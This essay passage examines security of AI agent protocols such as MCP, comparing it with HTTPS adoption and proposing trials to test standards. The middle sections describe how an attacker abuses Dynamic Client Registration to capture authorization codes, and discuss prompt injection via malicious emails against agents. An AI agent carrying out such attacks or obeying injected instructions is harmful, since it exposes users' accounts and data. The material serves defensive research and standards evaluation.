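*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) reports that in February 2017 only 44 of 100 leading websites outside Google used HTTPS by default, and only 10% of roughly a million sites did. But use was growing quickly. Among the leading sites, 24 had used it by default a year earlier, and Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* put the number at 71 later in 2017. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

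Several changes gave websites more reason to use encryption. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates and had more than 20 million in use by January 2017. Early that year, Chrome and Firefox started warning people about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. Chrome labelled all unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018, as Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) recounts. The US government had ordered federal agencies in 2015 to encrypt their websites. The digital rights group EFF cites figures showing that about 70% of federal domains came to support HTTPS, compared with about 33% of the top million sites.

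These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms, such as Squarespace, that added support for HTTPS. They think the operators of leading sites responded to public demand and wanted to use new browser features that work only with encryption. The federal figures suggest the mandate helped, but they come from two different surveys, and government agencies differ from ordinary website owners in many ways.

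Wide adoption didn't remove the danger either. Thompson and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one unencrypted page. If someone opens 1,000 pages and 98% are encrypted, an attacker on the network still has 20 opportunities. Twenty-six years after the specification, in October 2026, Chrome therefore began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Even complete encryption wouldn't protect people from a dishonest website.

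### Adding security to agent protocols late

If agent protocols follow the same path, a secure method could exist for years before most developers use it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest ways to speed up adoption for MCP, based on what worked for HTTPS. Free tools could scan and certify servers automatically. The official software kits could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server. Large companies and government agencies could require certification for the servers that matter most to them.

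Free tools and safer default settings should come before widespread warnings. Google tested its latest warning about unencrypted pages on a small share of users first and found that the typical user would see it less than once a week. In 2015, when most page visits were unencrypted, the same warning would have appeared constantly and people would have learned to ignore it. MCP is closer to the web of 2015. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in.

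HTTPS already worked by 2000, but many important security features for agents still have no technical definition. Certifying a server does little good if nobody knows what a safe server should do.

Keeping old software working can also preserve old weaknesses. MCP kept Dynamic Client Registration as a fallback, so if a server supports both this and the newer method, an attacker can choose the older, weaker one.

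### What tests of MCP servers found

Zhou and colleagues tested how well servers protect the accounts that agents use. When someone connects an agent to an online service, the server asks them to approve the connection, then sends a one-time code to an address that the agent's software has registered. Dynamic Client Registration lets the software register itself and choose that address. If the server accepts any address, an attacker can register their own and send the victim a link to the real approval page. When the victim clicks "approve", the code goes to the attacker, who may be able to use it to get into the account.

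The researchers found 325 flaws in the 119 servers they examined, with at least one in every server. The 96.6% mentioned earlier had registration flaws such as this one, but that figure doesn't apply to all MCP servers with authorisation. The 119 servers all supported Dynamic Client Registration and made up only about 5% of the 2,428 servers found to use OAuth. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers that were behind strict company access controls and may be better protected.

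The flaws had different causes. Since March 2025, MCP's specification has required agents' software to use PKCE, a check that makes a stolen authorization code useless to anyone else. This requirement was sound, but some developers failed to implement it, and their servers accepted requests without PKCE. The registration problems arose partly from the advice itself, because the recommended method was so hard to implement safely.

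The study provides less evidence about harm, because the researchers deliberately stopped before reaching real users' data and didn't measure how often criminals had exploited the flaws. Most of the servers without a login that they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

### Gaps that compliance can't close

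Some weaknesses remain even if a company follows every available standard. Otsuka and colleagues compared ten documents on agent identity and judged only one ready for production use. It covers WIMSE and SPIFFE, related methods of giving running software short-lived credentials. These credentials identify the software but don't determine what it may do.

The gap is clearest when agents delegate work. Suppose a customer asks an AI travel agent to book a flight for under $500. It passes the payment to a second agent, which uses a third to convert the currency. Each agent should receive no more power than the one before it, and the bank should be able to trace the payment back to the customer's $500 limit. OAuth handles the first handover well, but no standard in use lets the bank check the whole chain. Otsuka and colleagues also found no standard way to verify that an agent's action matches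 what its owner meant. They based these conclusions on documents and did not test any systems.

Prompt injection is harder to fix. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mostafavi (2026) contrasts agents with conventional software, which can keep data separate from instructions. For example, a programmer can mark what a user types into a web form as data so that the database never runs it as a command. A standard can require this and an auditor can check it, but agents have no equivalent fix that a standard could require. Even if every expert agreed that prompt injection belongs at the top of OWASP's list, their agreement would not provide a reliable defence against it.

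Partial defences are still worth having. Koch and Wellbrock cite ToolSafe, a system that checks an agent's actions step by step and that cut harmful tool use by 65% on average. But attackers can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 200 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Advice to limit an agent's permissions is therefore likely to be more dependable than advice to detect every attack.

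### How to test whether a standard works

None of these studies of agents compares organisations that follow a standard with similar organisations that don't, so the effect of agent standards on actual harm is still an open question. All the servers in Zhou and colleagues' main test used the same registration method, and OWASP used its incident records to rank risks, not to measure the effect of its list. Bucknall and colleagues recommend empirical studies of MCP's security as future work.

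A simple comparison of incident rates could easily give the wrong answer, because careful organisations tend to adopt standards first. Suppose there are 500 careful companies and 500 careless ones. Each year 4% of the careful companies and 12% of the careless ones have a serious incident, whether or not they follow the standard. If 80% of the careful companies adopt it but only 20% of the careless ones do, the results look like this:

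| | Careful | Careless | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 400 | 100 | 28 | 5.6% |
| Non-adopters | 100 | 400 | 52 | 10.4% |

The standard appears to cut incidents almost in half, even though it has no effect. Adverse selection would instead make a useful standard look harmful. Researchers could adjust for company size, industry and security budget, much as Edelman did for popularity, but carefulness is hard to measure.

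A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could recruit companies that already run agents and offer a random half free help with adopting a standard. The other half would get the same number of hours of general security advice, so that any difference would come from the standard and not the extra attention. Some companies would ignore the offer and others would adopt the standard without it, so the researchers should compare the two whole groups. Comparing only the companies that adopted the standard would bring back the original bias.

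Suppose the offer raises adoption from 20% to 60%, and the share of companies that fail a simulated attack falls from 30% to 24%. The offer led an extra 40% of companies to adopt the standard and reduced the overall failure rate by 6 percentage points. Among the companies that adopted the standard because of the offer, the failure rate therefore fell by 6/0.4, or 15 percentage points.

Simulated attacks would be a better measure than reported incidents. Companies that follow a standard may keep better logs and so discover more of their own incidents, which would make them look less secure. Serious incidents are also rare. With one simulated attack per company, the trial would need about 850 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of attacks that succeed from 30% to 24%. It would need nearly 11,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a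 fall in real incidents from 2% to 1.5% a year. The testers could plant fake customer records and see whether an agent leaks them, without putting real data at risk.

The trial should also measure each step between the standard and the result. Researchers could attack identical agents in a laboratory, with and without the recommended controls, to test whether the controls work. They could then inspect the companies' settings and logs to see whether staff applied them. Self-reports wouldn't be enough, as MORSECORP's inflated score shows. The researchers would have to repeat the attacks regularly, because an update to the underlying model can make an agent easier or harder to fool.

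A third group could receive the same advice without the issuer's name. If companies carried out more of the advice when it came with OWASP's or NIST's name, the difference would directly measure that body's authority. The simulated attacks would show whether the extra compliance made the companies safer.

Such a trial would be expensive, and companies that volunteer may be unusually interested in security. A purchasing rule could provide a cheaper test. If a government required an agent standard for contracts above $1 million, researchers could compare suppliers with contracts just above and just below that amount. The two groups should be about equally careful, as long as suppliers can't adjust the size of their contracts to avoid the rule.
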